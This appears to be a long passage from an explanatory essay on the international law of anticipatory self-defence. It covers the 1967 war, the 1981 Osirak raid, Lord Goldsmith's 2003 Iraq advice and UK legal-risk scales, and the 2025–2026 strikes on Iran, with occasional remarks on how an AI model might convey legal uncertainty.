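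Historians also disagree about how much responsibility Israel bears for the crisis. Azure, an Israeli journal, published a reply accusing some scholars of writing as though Arab actions had little to do with the war. That dispute matters for blame, but a country that helped cause a crisis may still face an imminent attack.

### When the facts change after the judgment

Some lawyers changed their minds as the evidence came out. The American scholar Richard Falk first judged that Israel had acted in legitimate self-defence, but later withdrew that view. Quigley's *Into the Intro* (2013), which introduces his book on the 1967 war, uses declassified documents to question the claim that Israel's strike was pre-emptive. New evidence can lead a lawyer to reverse a conclusion without changing their view of the legal rule.

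Whether new evidence should change the verdict depends on how the law treats mistakes. Suppose Norland bombs Sudria's launchers because of an intercepted order to fire, and thirty years later a historian proves the order was a forgery. If the law requires only a reasonable belief based on sound evidence, the raid may still have been lawful. If the law requires that an attack was actually coming, the raid was unlawful from the start.

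The International Court leaned towards the stricter view in 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States. It described the requirement of necessity as objective and left the state using force no margin of discretion. But the United States claimed to be responding to attacks that had already happened, so the judges did not have to decide how to treat a state that reasonably but wrongly expects an attack. The Chatham House principles put more weight on good faith and on the evidence a government has when it acts.

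Whether Israel's 1967 strike was lawful depends on the legal test and the facts. If self-defence requires an attack to be actually imminent, and the American reading of Egypt's deployments was right, the strike was unlawful. If a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent is enough, the answer depends on whether Israel's ministers held that belief and had good grounds for it. If the blockade was itself an armed attack, the answer depends on whether so large a response was necessary and proportionate.

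Whether the strike on Egypt was lawful also affects the legal case on the other fronts. By Israel's account, Jordan and Syria fired on Israel before it attacked them, so its response looks like ordinary self-defence. But if the strike on Egypt was unlawful, Egypt's allies had a right to help defend it.

### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel acknowledged the raid and defended it as lawful. Its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons for use against Israel, and that Israel had exercised its inherent right of self-defence. The reactor was due to start operating within weeks or months, and the Israeli government argued that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

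Israel argued that this was its last chance to act, but it was the last chance to destroy the reactor safely. Iraq had no bomb and no known plan to launch a particular attack, so the raid was preventive even though Israel had a real deadline.

On 19 June, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, strongly condemning the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The Council found that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors. It also noted that Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the agency had found its safeguards in Iraq satisfactory. The Council's voting record lists all fifteen members in favour, including the United States.

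Both law and diplomacy shaped the 1981 Security Council resolution. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister, and it imposed no sanctions. Its condemnation of Israel is a political body's formal finding, not a court judgment, but the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for it.

The fifteen members held different theories of self-defence. Mexico argued that no state may claim self-defence without an armed attack, and that the Charter had abolished preventive war. Britain objected that Iraq had not attacked and that Israel had no instant and overwhelming need to act. Sierra Leone, which took part in the debate without a vote, also relied on this test, known as the *Caroline* formula. A government can condemn a raid for failing that test and still accept that some force before an attack is lawful. Kirkpatrick's reason was that Israel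 had not exhausted peaceful means.

The resolution contains none of these reasons. It quotes the ban on force in Article 2(4) and does not mention Article 51, so it doesn't settle whether a state may strike before an imminent attack. A model's answer can include the Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the Charter, but it would be false to add that the Council outlawed anticipatory self-defence.

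### Later defences of the raid

Some lawyers have argued that the Council was wrong. The American scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote in 1983 that the raid fell outside Article 2(4) because it took no Iraqi territory and did not threaten Iraq's independence. That reading leaves very little of the ban, since a state could bomb almost any single target abroad as long as it took no territory and left the other state independent. The Australian scholar Timothy McCormack defended the raid in a 1996 book as self-defence against a nuclear threat. He has to treat Iraq's hostility and its reactor as enough to justify force, without pointing to a particular attack.

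Yoram Dinstein argues that Israel and Iraq had been at war since 1948 and had never ended that war, so the 1981 raid was part of it and did not have to be justified as anticipatory self-defence. Iraq did refuse to sign an armistice in 1949. But the two armies had last fought in 1973, and on this theory either country could lawfully have bombed the other on any day since, without showing any new danger.

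Others defend the raid on the ground that it kept a nuclear bomb from Saddam Hussein. However, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one in response. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. Iraq was close to being able to build one ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

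The raid's legality depends on the situation when the aircraft took off on 7 June 1981, not on whether the raid delayed an Iraqi weapon. Later events matter only as evidence of that situation. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq's secret programme began because of the raid, the programme's discovery after 1991 cannot show what Iraq was doing beforehand, though people often cite it to vindicate Israel.

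## Iraq, 2003, and how a legal adviser stated his doubts

On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, sent the prime minister, Tony Blair, secret advice on whether it would be lawful. He weighed the arguments on both sides in thirty-six paragraphs, now public as *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*, and concluded that "a reasonable case" could be made for using force without a new decision by the Security Council. On 17 March he told Parliament, in about three hundred words, that authority to use force existed.

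Much like an AI model asked about a disputed strike, Goldsmith faced a question that lawyers disagreed on and no court was likely to settle. Both of his answers are on record, as is his later explanation of why they differ.

### The American doctrine of pre-emption

In September 2002 President George W. Bush's government published a National Security Strategy, which argued that the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. It argued that the case for acting first grew stronger as the threat grew graver. The strategy called this pre-emption, but much of what it covers is preventive self-defence.

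Goldsmith rejected the American doctrine in his third paragraph. He accepted force against an imminent attack, and allowed that the meaning of "imminent" might vary when the danger came from terrorists or nuclear weapons. If the doctrine went further than that, he wrote, it was not one that "exists or is recognised in international law". Sabouri, in *Anticipatory Self-Defence*, a paper for a Belgian defence institute, also concludes that the international community broadly rejects preventive war. But Sabouri permits self-defence only against an actual armed attack, which would also rule out the force against imminent attacks that Goldsmith accepted.

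Britain therefore did not claim self-defence. The United States also relied mainly on Security Council resolutions when it wrote to the Council on 20 March 2003. A model can reasonably discuss the invasion as an example of the Bush doctrine, but giving pre-emption as Britain's legal justification is a factual error.

### Three resolutions

The British case depended on permission the UN Security Council had given twelve years earlier. In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out and restore peace in the area. In 1991, in Resolution 687, it set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Britain held that the ceasefire had suspended the permission without ending it, so a serious enough breach of the terms could revive it. Lawyers call this the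 revival argument. Britain and the United States had already used it to justify bombing Iraq in December 1998.

In Resolution 1441, of 8 November 2002, the Security Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. The Council decided in advance that false statements and a failure to cooperate fully would amount to a further material breach. Any such breach would be reported to the Council "for assessment", and it would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council did not specify in the resolution what would follow if it met and decided nothing.

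The argument for using force without another Security Council decision relied on the word "consider". France and Russia had proposed wording that would have required the Council to decide, but the final text did not include it. However, the word "assessment" suggests that the Council meant to judge how serious any breach was. Goldsmith pointed out that otherwise the Council's meeting would be a formality, because states could go to war even if an overwhelming majority of its members opposed war.

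Britain and the United States also disagreed about who could decide whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire. The Americans thought that each state could judge for itself. Britain had always held that only the Council could do so, and Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared the American view. The British argument therefore worked only if the Council had already made that judgement, in Resolution 1441, about breaches that had not yet happened.

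### What "a reasonable case" meant

Goldsmith accepted the revival argument, as earlier attorneys general had, but warned Blair that it was "controversial" and that few academic commentators accepted it. He was less sure that Resolution 1441 was enough to revive the permission. American officials had assured him that France knew it was voting only for a discussion, but he had little evidence of this beyond "a couple of telegrams", and a court might refuse to consider private negotiations at all.

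The legal adviser said the "safest legal course" was another Security Council resolution. He thought a reasonable case could be made without one, but he would not be confident of winning in court. A court "might well conclude" that the Council had to decide again, he said, though the opposite view could also reasonably be held.

Goldsmith later explained the phrase to the Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016. According to the Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, he meant a case he would be content to argue in court "with a reasonable prospect of success". He was not judging whether the case was right. Cathy Adams, a lawyer in his office, told the Inquiry that the term had no special meaning in international law. Goldsmith thought a reasonable case was enough because British forces had fought on that basis before,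 including over Kosovo in 1999.

"Reasonable" could describe a case with an even chance of success or one that would probably lose, and Goldsmith did not give Blair a probability. But the advice as a whole gave Blair a fair idea of the risk, because Goldsmith explained where the argument was weak and how a court might reject it.

### The answer ten days later

In his written answer of 17 March, Goldsmith (2003) set out the legal basis in eight numbered steps, from Resolution 678 to the conclusion that the authority to use force "has revived and so continues today". That conclusion is compatible with his earlier March advice, but the answer omits most of the doubts he expressed there.

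| Question | Advice to Blair, 7 March | Answer to Parliament, 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| Can an old permission revive? | Yes, but the argument is controversial and few academics accept it | Yes |
| Must the Council decide again? | The text is unclear, and there are arguments on both sides | No, it need only receive reports and discuss them |
| Has Iraq failed to comply? | Blair must consider "extremely carefully" whether the evidence is strong enough | "It is plain" that it has |
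| What might a court do? | It might well require another decision, and opponents have several possible routes to court | No mention |
| What is the safest course? | Another resolution | No mention |
| What limits apply to the war? | Force must be proportionate, and regime change cannot be its objective | No mention |

The answer had some merit because a reader could follow its steps and dispute any of them, which is harder to do with a bare "yes". Two barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, did so the next day and concluded that war without a new resolution would violate international law. MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003) reproduces their text.

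Readers of the written answer by Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, could not tell that he had recently shared some of the critics' doubts. A Foreign Office paper published the same day gave more detail but argued for the same side. Sir Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, told the Iraq Inquiry that by then the lawyers preparing these documents were in "advocacy mode". Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that Goldsmith had published his "advice", but the Inquiry found that the written answer was neither his advice nor his legal opinion.

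### Why Goldsmith changed his answer

Goldsmith had been much more doubtful a few months earlier. In November 2002 he told Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. *Iraq legal advice published*, a politics.co.uk staff article, reports that he still thought an invasion would be illegal in January 2003, and that he attributed his change of mind to a visit to Washington. He heard the American account of the negotiations there in February, and by 27 February he was telling Blair's officials that a reasonable case existed.

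Goldsmith had said there was a reasonable case that force would be lawful without another resolution. Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, and Juliet Wheldon, the government's senior legal official, who was acting on behalf of the civil service, each asked for a yes or no. After these requests, Goldsmith told his staff on 13 March that the "better view" was that force would be lawful without another resolution.

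He told the Inquiry that he had no new legal arguments and had answered "a different question". He had earlier asked whether there was a reasonable case, and now had to say which case was better. He denied that the consequences for the government had influenced him, but said he had cared about the soldiers and officials who might be personally liable if the war was illegal.

That explanation is coherent, since a lawyer can call a case reasonable one week and decide the next that it is also the stronger one. But the soldiers' position was a reason to give them a clear answer, not a reason for that answer to be yes. Goldsmith had also partly weighed the two cases on 7 March, when he wrote that a court might well decide against Britain. He did not publicly explain how he had resolved those doubts.

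The last condition of the legal case was that Iraq had failed to cooperate, so on 14 March Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that he believed it had. A reply the next day confirmed that this was his "unequivocal view". UN weapons inspectors were then reporting better cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no nuclear weapons programme. Blair later told the Iraq Inquiry that the cooperation was still neither full nor immediate, and the resolution required both. The Inquiry found that he had neither sought nor received considered advice on whether the evidence was strong enough.

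### The lawyers who said no

The Foreign Office's lawyers thought the war illegal. On 24 January 2003, Wood wrote to the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that Britain could not lawfully use force without a further Security Council decision. Straw replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it. Wood told the Inquiry that Straw had found him dogmatic and thought international law rather vague. Wood thought the dispute was about the meaning of one text, and that its meaning was clear enough. He also thought a government should be more scrupulous about the law when no court is likely to check its reasoning.

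Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, who later wrote the Chatham House principles, resigned. She wrote in her resignation letter that the office had given the same advice before and after Resolution 1441, and that an unlawful war on this scale would be a crime of aggression. She also wrote that Goldsmith had indicated to the office that he agreed, until his advice of 7 March. Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* describes how the letter's eventual publication increased the pressure on the government to release that advice. The government released it in April 2005, after parts had leaked.

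Christopher Greenwood, then a professor of international law, told Goldsmith on 13 March that he agreed with his analysis, and Lord Mayhew, a former Conservative attorney general, supported it publicly. A fair report of the disagreement would include both men's views and Goldsmith's own remark that the revival argument had little academic support.

### What the Inquiry decided, and what it left alone

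Chilcot's committee called the process by which the government had decided that there was a legal basis for the war "far from satisfactory". It did not rule on whether the war was legal, which it considered a matter for an internationally recognised court.

The Iraq Inquiry's main criticism concerned the cabinet meeting of 17 March. Ministers received the written answer but no paper setting out the conflicting arguments. Goldsmith recalled telling them that there was "another point of view", after which the legal discussion stopped. Clare Short, the international development secretary, said that colleagues had jeered at her when she asked why the advice was so late. Straw and others did not remember it that way. The inquiry concluded that the cabinet had not been misled, but that ministers should have known about the legal uncertainties before such a serious decision. It also concluded that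 Goldsmith should have been required to provide written advice explaining his new position and the risk of a legal challenge.

### Putting a number on legal doubt

Since 2015, British government lawyers have had a common scale for this kind of doubt. The Attorney General's Office issued the current version, *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026), on 8 September. Lawyers estimate the chance that a legal challenge would succeed if someone brought one, and place it in one of four bands. They separately assess how likely a challenge is and how much damage it would do.

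The bands are the same as those in the *Attorney General's Guidance on Legal Risk* (2022), but the words attached to them have changed.

| Chance that a challenge would succeed | Government's arguments, in the 2022 version | Government's arguments, in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | Strong | Strong |
| 30–50% | Stronger than the other side's | Good |
| 50–70% | Comparable with the other side's | Supporting, but more likely to lose than win |
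| Over 70% | At least "respectable" | "Tenable", but significantly more likely to lose |
| No respectable or tenable argument | Unlawful on the face of it | Unlawful |

A minister who was told in 2022 that the arguments were "comparable" might have thought the chances were even, when the government could have had a 65 percent chance of losing. Stating the percentage prevents that mistake. Peretz (2024), a barrister who advised the government, writes in *The Policy Exchange Paper on the Attorney General's New Legal Risk Guidelines* that he found the consistency between departments particularly helpful.

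The word "respectable" caused more trouble. It meant an argument that a government lawyer could properly put to a court, even if it was a poor one. According to the Law Gazette, Richard Hermer, attorney general from 2024, complained to MPs that ministers were told there was a respectable argument for a policy without being told what that meant. His version of the guidance, the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Legal Risk Guidance* (2024), replaced the word with "tenable". It required lawyers to explain that the government was significantly more likely to lose with such an argument, and allowed relying on one only as a last resort.

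The 2026 version keeps the word "tenable" but no longer describes relying on a tenable argument as a last resort. A minister may now properly go ahead on any tenable argument, however high the risk. Lawyers must call a decision unlawful only if there is no tenable argument for it, but they should still give "full merits" advice on the strength of both sides wherever practicable.

Goldsmith told the Inquiry that in practice he treated "respectable" and "reasonable" as the same test for a legal case. On today's scale, a merely respectable case means the government has over a 70 percent chance of losing. His talk of a reasonable prospect of success sounds more hopeful than that. The "better view" of 13 March implies that by then he put the chance of losing below half. A percentage in each document would have shown how much his estimate had changed.

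The scale also applies to international law, including questions that no court will hear. Lawyers must then estimate what a court would probably decide, and their accuracy is hard to check. A weather forecaster who predicts a 40 percent chance of rain can later check how often it rained on days given that forecast, but lawyers who assess the legality of wars almost never get a ruling. If a model gave "a 40 percent chance that this strike was lawful", it would likewise be expressing a judgement with no record of results behind it.

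Jonathan Jones, who headed the government's legal service when the scale began, also notes with concern in *New government, new legal risk guidance* (Jones, 2026) that ministers could now properly take a step that is 90 percent likely to be unlawful if no court will ever consider it. Under the 2024 version, lawyers had to scrutinise such cases very carefully. A decision to go to war is an obvious example, and Wood's argument for extra care applies to it directly.

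### What a yes or no leaves out

A lawyer's "yes" can mean that they are 51 percent sure, that they are 99 percent sure, or only that a tenable argument exists. On the 2026 scale, a lawyer could truthfully tell a minister that a strike is not "unlawful" while expecting a court to rule against it. Someone who asks an AI model whether a strike was legal wants to know what the law most likely is, so a model that answers "yes" because a government has an arguable case would mislead them.

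A chain of confident steps, like the one in the written answer, also hides where the doubt lies and how quickly small doubts add up. To take invented figures, suppose a lawyer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the revival argument is sound. If it is, there is a 60 percent chance that Resolution 1441 was enough, and if both hold, a 90 percent chance that Iraq had failed to comply. The lawyer favours the government on each point, but the British case needed all three, and the chance that all three hold is only about 43 percent.

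Straw argued that ministers lost nothing, because the newspapers were full of the legal debate. But that debate among outside lawyers did not tell ministers that the government's own lawyer thought a court might well rule against it. Short had wanted to question Goldsmith in cabinet, yet the next morning she wrote to Labour colleagues that his view was what mattered and that it was "unequivocal". She later accused him of misleading the cabinet.

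### Why those who must act want an answer

Boyce had to either order troops into Iraq or not, even if the war was only 60 percent likely to be lawful. He wanted one line on legality for his directive to the forces, and soldiers who disobey a lawful command commit an offence. If the attorney general had not decided whether the war was lawful, each commander and official would have had to judge alone, with less expertise and less information. John Reid, a cabinet minister who had the chance to read the March advice, told the Inquiry that he wanted to know whether the war was lawful and did not want "some long 'balancing' legal opinion".

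Someone with an interest in the result may also turn a hedged answer into a yes or no once the lawyer has given it. According to the diary of Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, Blair feared that any nuance would let opponents in the cabinet claim that the war was illegal. Blair opened a meeting on 11 March by saying that the advice "made it clear that a reasonable case could be made".

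Goldsmith could have met both needs by telling ministers that he thought the war lawful on balance, that a court might well disagree, and that the legal case depended on strong evidence of Iraqi non-compliance. That would have given Boyce his answer and the cabinet a reason to examine the evidence. Most people who ask an AI model about an air strike do not have to order one, so they need a yes or no less than Boyce did, but it is just as useful for them to know how a court might disagree and what evidence the answer depends on.

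## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, missile facilities and people who worked on the nuclear programme. Iran fired missiles at Israel in return. On 22 June American aircraft bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire ended the fighting two days later, after more than a thousand deaths, most of them in Iran.

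On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran together, on a much larger scale. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and set out to destroy the country's missiles, missile factories and navy. Iran retaliated against Israel and also fired on Arab states in the region. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Devdiscourse's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). In June Iran condemned new American air strikes as a breach of the ceasefire, as the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *‘Criminal’ US strikes clear breach of international law, makes ceasefire ‘meaningless’* (2026).

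A UN fact-finding mission has since concluded that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have supported this finding better. The finding does not settle whether the United States could lawfully attack Iran in the first place.

### The grounds the attackers gave

In June 2025 Israel justified its strikes largely by claiming an imminent threat. Its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, made the case in a letter to the Security Council, annexed to Danon's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). He wrote that intelligence had shown Iran speeding up secret work on a nuclear weapon, and that Iran planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He called the operation the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran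 from getting nuclear weapons. He also argued that Iran was substantially involved in attacks on Israel by Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, and described the fighting as part of an ongoing armed conflict.

The American government said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) described Israel's attack as the latest stage of a conflict that Iran had been waging for almost 47 years.

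In 2026 the United States claimed to be defending itself as well as Israel. Its ambassador, Michael Waltz, reported the war under Article 51 in a letter to the United Nations (US Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). He called the new operation the latest stage of the same armed conflict and listed several aims, including protecting American forces and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. He wrote that any analysis of imminence must consider decades of Iranian conduct, but he did not identify an attack that Iran was about to launch. Israel sent its own letter the same day. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that Israel argued that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have reached a point where Israel could no longer defend itself effectively.

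American officials gave other explanations in public. President Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel was about to strike anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces, though he later backed away from this.

Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, made the fullest official case for the American strikes of 2026 in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), published on 21 April. He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" and argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. Anyone who defends those strikes as a response to an imminent attack is therefore using an argument that the American government has given up.

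### The best case for legality

The best case that the strikes were legal begins with earlier attacks. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. US intelligence counted at least 190 attacks on American forces that militias carried out with the Iranian military's help between October 2023 and November 2024, according to *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America’s*, JINSA's reprint of a Washington Post article by Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie. If these amount to an armed attack by Iran, Israel and the United States both had a right of self-defence well before June 2025, and the remaining question is whether that right had lapsed.

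Corn and Kittrie, both American law professors, argue that it had not. In their view, a state that has been attacked does not need a new justification for each strike. It may keep fighting until its enemy is no longer able or willing to attack, and it may choose when to strike. As evidence that Iran was still active just before the war, they note that on 3 February 2026 American forces shot down an Iranian drone that had approached an aircraft carrier, and that hours later Iranian gunboats threatened to seize an American-flagged tanker.

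Charles Dunlap, a retired American military lawyer, develops this argument in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He quotes Ken Watkin, once the Canadian forces' senior lawyer, who also sees the 2026 war as the continuation of an existing conflict. Dunlap cites research by Tom Ruys to show that minor incidents can together amount to an armed attack. Ruys found that several states had relied on this idea, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran itself.

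The Algemeiner's *The US Attack on Iran Was Legal* (2025) defended the American bombing of June 2025 as collective self-defence of an ally that Iran had already attacked.

Dunlap separately argues that the threat was imminent. He judges imminence by the last chance to act and by the harm a nuclear weapon would do. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it could have enriched to weapons grade within days. International inspectors can no longer say for certain where that uranium is. Dunlap had written thirteen years earlier that the evidence did not yet justify a strike on Iran's nuclear programme.

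The argument from past attacks is better because it does not depend on a right to preventive war. A lawyer who believes self-defense requires an actual armed attack could accept it, provided that Iran was responsible for the attacks and that they had not ended.

### Does an existing conflict make a new attack lawful?

Brian Finucane, who used to help draft Article 51 letters for the American government, answered Waltz in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), published in the American online journal Just Security. His main objection is that the existence of an armed conflict determines whether the laws of war apply, not whether a state may attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody thinks this made Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022 lawful.

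Rubinstein could reply that Russia started its conflict unlawfully and the United States did not, but he would then have to show who attacked whom and whether the attack was still going on. The existence of an ongoing armed conflict doesn't establish either. Finucane makes this point in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026). Capturing a single soldier can create an armed conflict between two states, because the laws of war are meant to protect prisoners from the outset. If an armed conflict also removed the need to justify new force, a country could bomb its neighbour's capital because the neighbour was holding one of its soldiers.

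Mary Ellen O'Connell rejects the argument for a different reason. In *Defending international law in the attacks on Iran*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she argues that Israel and Iran were not in an armed conflict when Israel struck in June 2025, because that requires organised fighting of some intensity. She dates their last exchange of air attacks to April 2024. Iran fired missiles again that October, but this still leaves about eight months of relative quiet before the June strikes. O'Connell sets a much higher threshold for an armed conflict than Finucane does, and they cannot both be right. Finucane's objection is harder to answer because it holds wherever the threshold lies.

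Rubinstein relies on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, as do Corn and Kittrie. Egan said that a state that has lawfully used force against an armed group need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before every later action, as long as hostilities have not ended. Rubinstein extends this from armed groups to states, and from imminence to necessity and proportionality. Finucane points out that the American government's own 2016 framework took the opposite position on necessity and proportionality, and continued to apply both during an armed conflict.

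Trump announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed Israel and Iran among eight conflicts he had ended. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Rubinstein's claim that no party had declared an end to hostilities. Rubinstein also names no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the ceasefire and 28 February. Corn and Kittrie cite the incidents of 3 February, but a drone that came too close and a threat to a tanker are a weak basis for a war.

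### Armed groups, allies and the nuclear threat

Iran has armed and paid groups that attack Israel and American forces. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons is not in itself an armed attack, but sending fighters, or being substantially involved in sending them, can be. So whether the groups' attacks count legally as Iran's depends on how closely Iran directed particular operations. The United States says it has established that Iran directed some of them. Finucane replies that it has not explained how the groups' attacks can be legally attributed to Iran.

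Dunlap answers that the United States has never accepted the Court's distinction between small uses of force and armed attacks. He quotes a 2012 speech in which Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, explained the American view. But Koh called the 2026 war "unlawful under both US and international law", according to Practice Source's *Law school professors say strikes on Iran violate international law*. A lawyer can evidently hold the broad American view of armed attack and still think this war illegal.

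The United States can rely on collective self-defence only if Israel itself had a right of self-defence. Rubinstein relies on Iran's missile barrages of 2024, and Finucane objects that both followed Israeli attacks. Iran fired in April 2024 after Israel killed Iranian officials in a government building in Damascus, and in October after the killing of a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. Retaliation for a finished attack is not self-defence, so these killings did not make Iran's barrages lawful. For the same reason, Israel could not use the October 2024 barrage to justify its strikes in June 2025 unless Iran's attack was in some sense still under way.

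Critics cite the American government's own statements to dispute the claim that Iran's nuclear threat justified force. When the United States voted to condemn the Osirak raid in 1981, it said that another state's capacity to injure or even destroy a country was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. Shortly before the 2026 war, Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

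*Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, gives a far more alarming account, in which Iran was less than two weeks from "breakout". But that figure comes from a remark the American secretary of state made in July 2024, before the bombing of June 2025 damaged the programme. Breakout time also measures only how fast a country could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The country would still have to build the weapon and decide to use it.

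The institute also cites the International Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as support for force when a state's survival is at stake. In that passage the judges could not decide whether a state may use *nuclear weapons* in an extreme case of self-defence, and they did not create a right to strike first.

To be lawful, the strikes also had to be necessary. Waltz wrote that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures because Iran would not negotiate in good faith. Oman, which was mediating, said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. Israel's attack in June 2025 had also come during negotiations. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether either set of talks would have succeeded, but Finucane argues that even if they had failed, a country's refusal to sign a nuclear agreement is not an armed attack.

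### "Not a close case"

On the day the 2026 war began, Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) called the strikes an unequivocal violation of the Charter and "not a close case". Marko Milanovic called them "clearly illegal" in Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law?* (2026). More than a hundred experts signed a letter reaching the same conclusion, which Globeistan reproduced in *Over 100 international law experts warn* (2026).

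Michael Schmitt's opinion carries particular weight here because he accepts a fairly broad right to strike early. In June 2025 he was open to treating Israel's attack as lawful anticipatory self-defence. A week before the 2026 war, Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman (2026), in *Expert Q&A*, found no such justification for an American strike. Because they were writing about the United States and before the war, their article is weaker evidence about Israel or about anything either government learned in the last week of February.

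O'Connell also uses the phrase "not a close case", but applies it to whether Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict in June 2025. A model that quotes the phrase has to check which question the writer was answering.

Two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, report a "broad consensus" among international lawyers that the 2026 operation went beyond lawful self-defence, and they share that view. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), their article in Just Security, is the one most likely to look like a dissent, because it describes the Iranian government as uniquely committed to destroying Israel and criticises international lawyers for offering threatened states no workable solution. They think Israel's best argument is that it was responding to an ongoing attack and had a last chance to act, but that the ceasefires and the damage to Iran's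 nuclear programme had made this harder to sustain. They find the separate American case "even more tenuous".

They focus on why many governments reacted so mildly. They suggest that some may have treated the operation as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase used about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Iran's government had lost much of its remaining sympathy abroad by killing many thousands of protesters in January 2026. They also see signs of a return to an old "right of self-preservation", under which a state could do almost anything to survive. They call this "highly problematic" because any state could abuse it.

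In *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Dannenbaum and Hamilton (2026) reject both ideas outright. They argue that a state that breaks a rule to improve it must offer a new rule that everyone may use, and that Israel and the United States offered none. Neither government sought approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly, and neither presented the war as a rescue of Iranian civilians. In their view, the governments that reacted mildly did so because they feared Trump or liked the likely outcome.

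The reply overstates how much Shany and Cohen want to change the law, though it has some basis for doing so. They wrote that the Council's paralysis should arguably have led to a broader reading of self-defence, and they called for a "pragmatic reevaluation" of the rules. But they also wanted institutions to deal with threats early enough that no state would feel driven to break the law. Neither pair has inside evidence of why governments held back. The two articles agree on whether the 2026 strikes were lawful.

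The claim of a consensus is fair if it means a large majority. Dunlap concedes that a "large segment" of international law scholars has found the strikes illegal, though he calls the result an echo chamber. He, Corn, Kittrie and Watkin are a minority with expertise in military law, and a model should not ignore them. Nobody counted opinions to establish the consensus, and only people who agree with a petition sign it. The majority also called the June 2025 strikes unlawful, and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) called them "manifest violations", but the minority then included Schmitt, Shany and Cohen.

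### The law as it is and as it should be

Some of these writers disagree about what the law now permits, and others about what it ought to permit. Finucane, O'Connell, Dannenbaum and Hamilton hold that existing law forbids the strikes, while Dunlap, Corn, Kittrie and Rubinstein hold that it allows them. A model can contrast these positions because they answer the same question.

Writers who want the law to change have usually accepted that the strikes broke it, or probably did. The Washington Post's *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality*, an opinion piece, says that the 2026 attack "arguably" violates the Charter as traditionally interpreted, and criticizes the law for treating the attack like Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In The Times of Israel's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* (2026), the British opposition politician David Wolfson argues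 that international law would be immoral if it could not restrain Iranian terrorism and mass murder. Neither piece is evidence that the strikes were legal. Dannenbaum and Hamilton instead want to reform the Security Council or let the General Assembly act when a veto blocks the Council.

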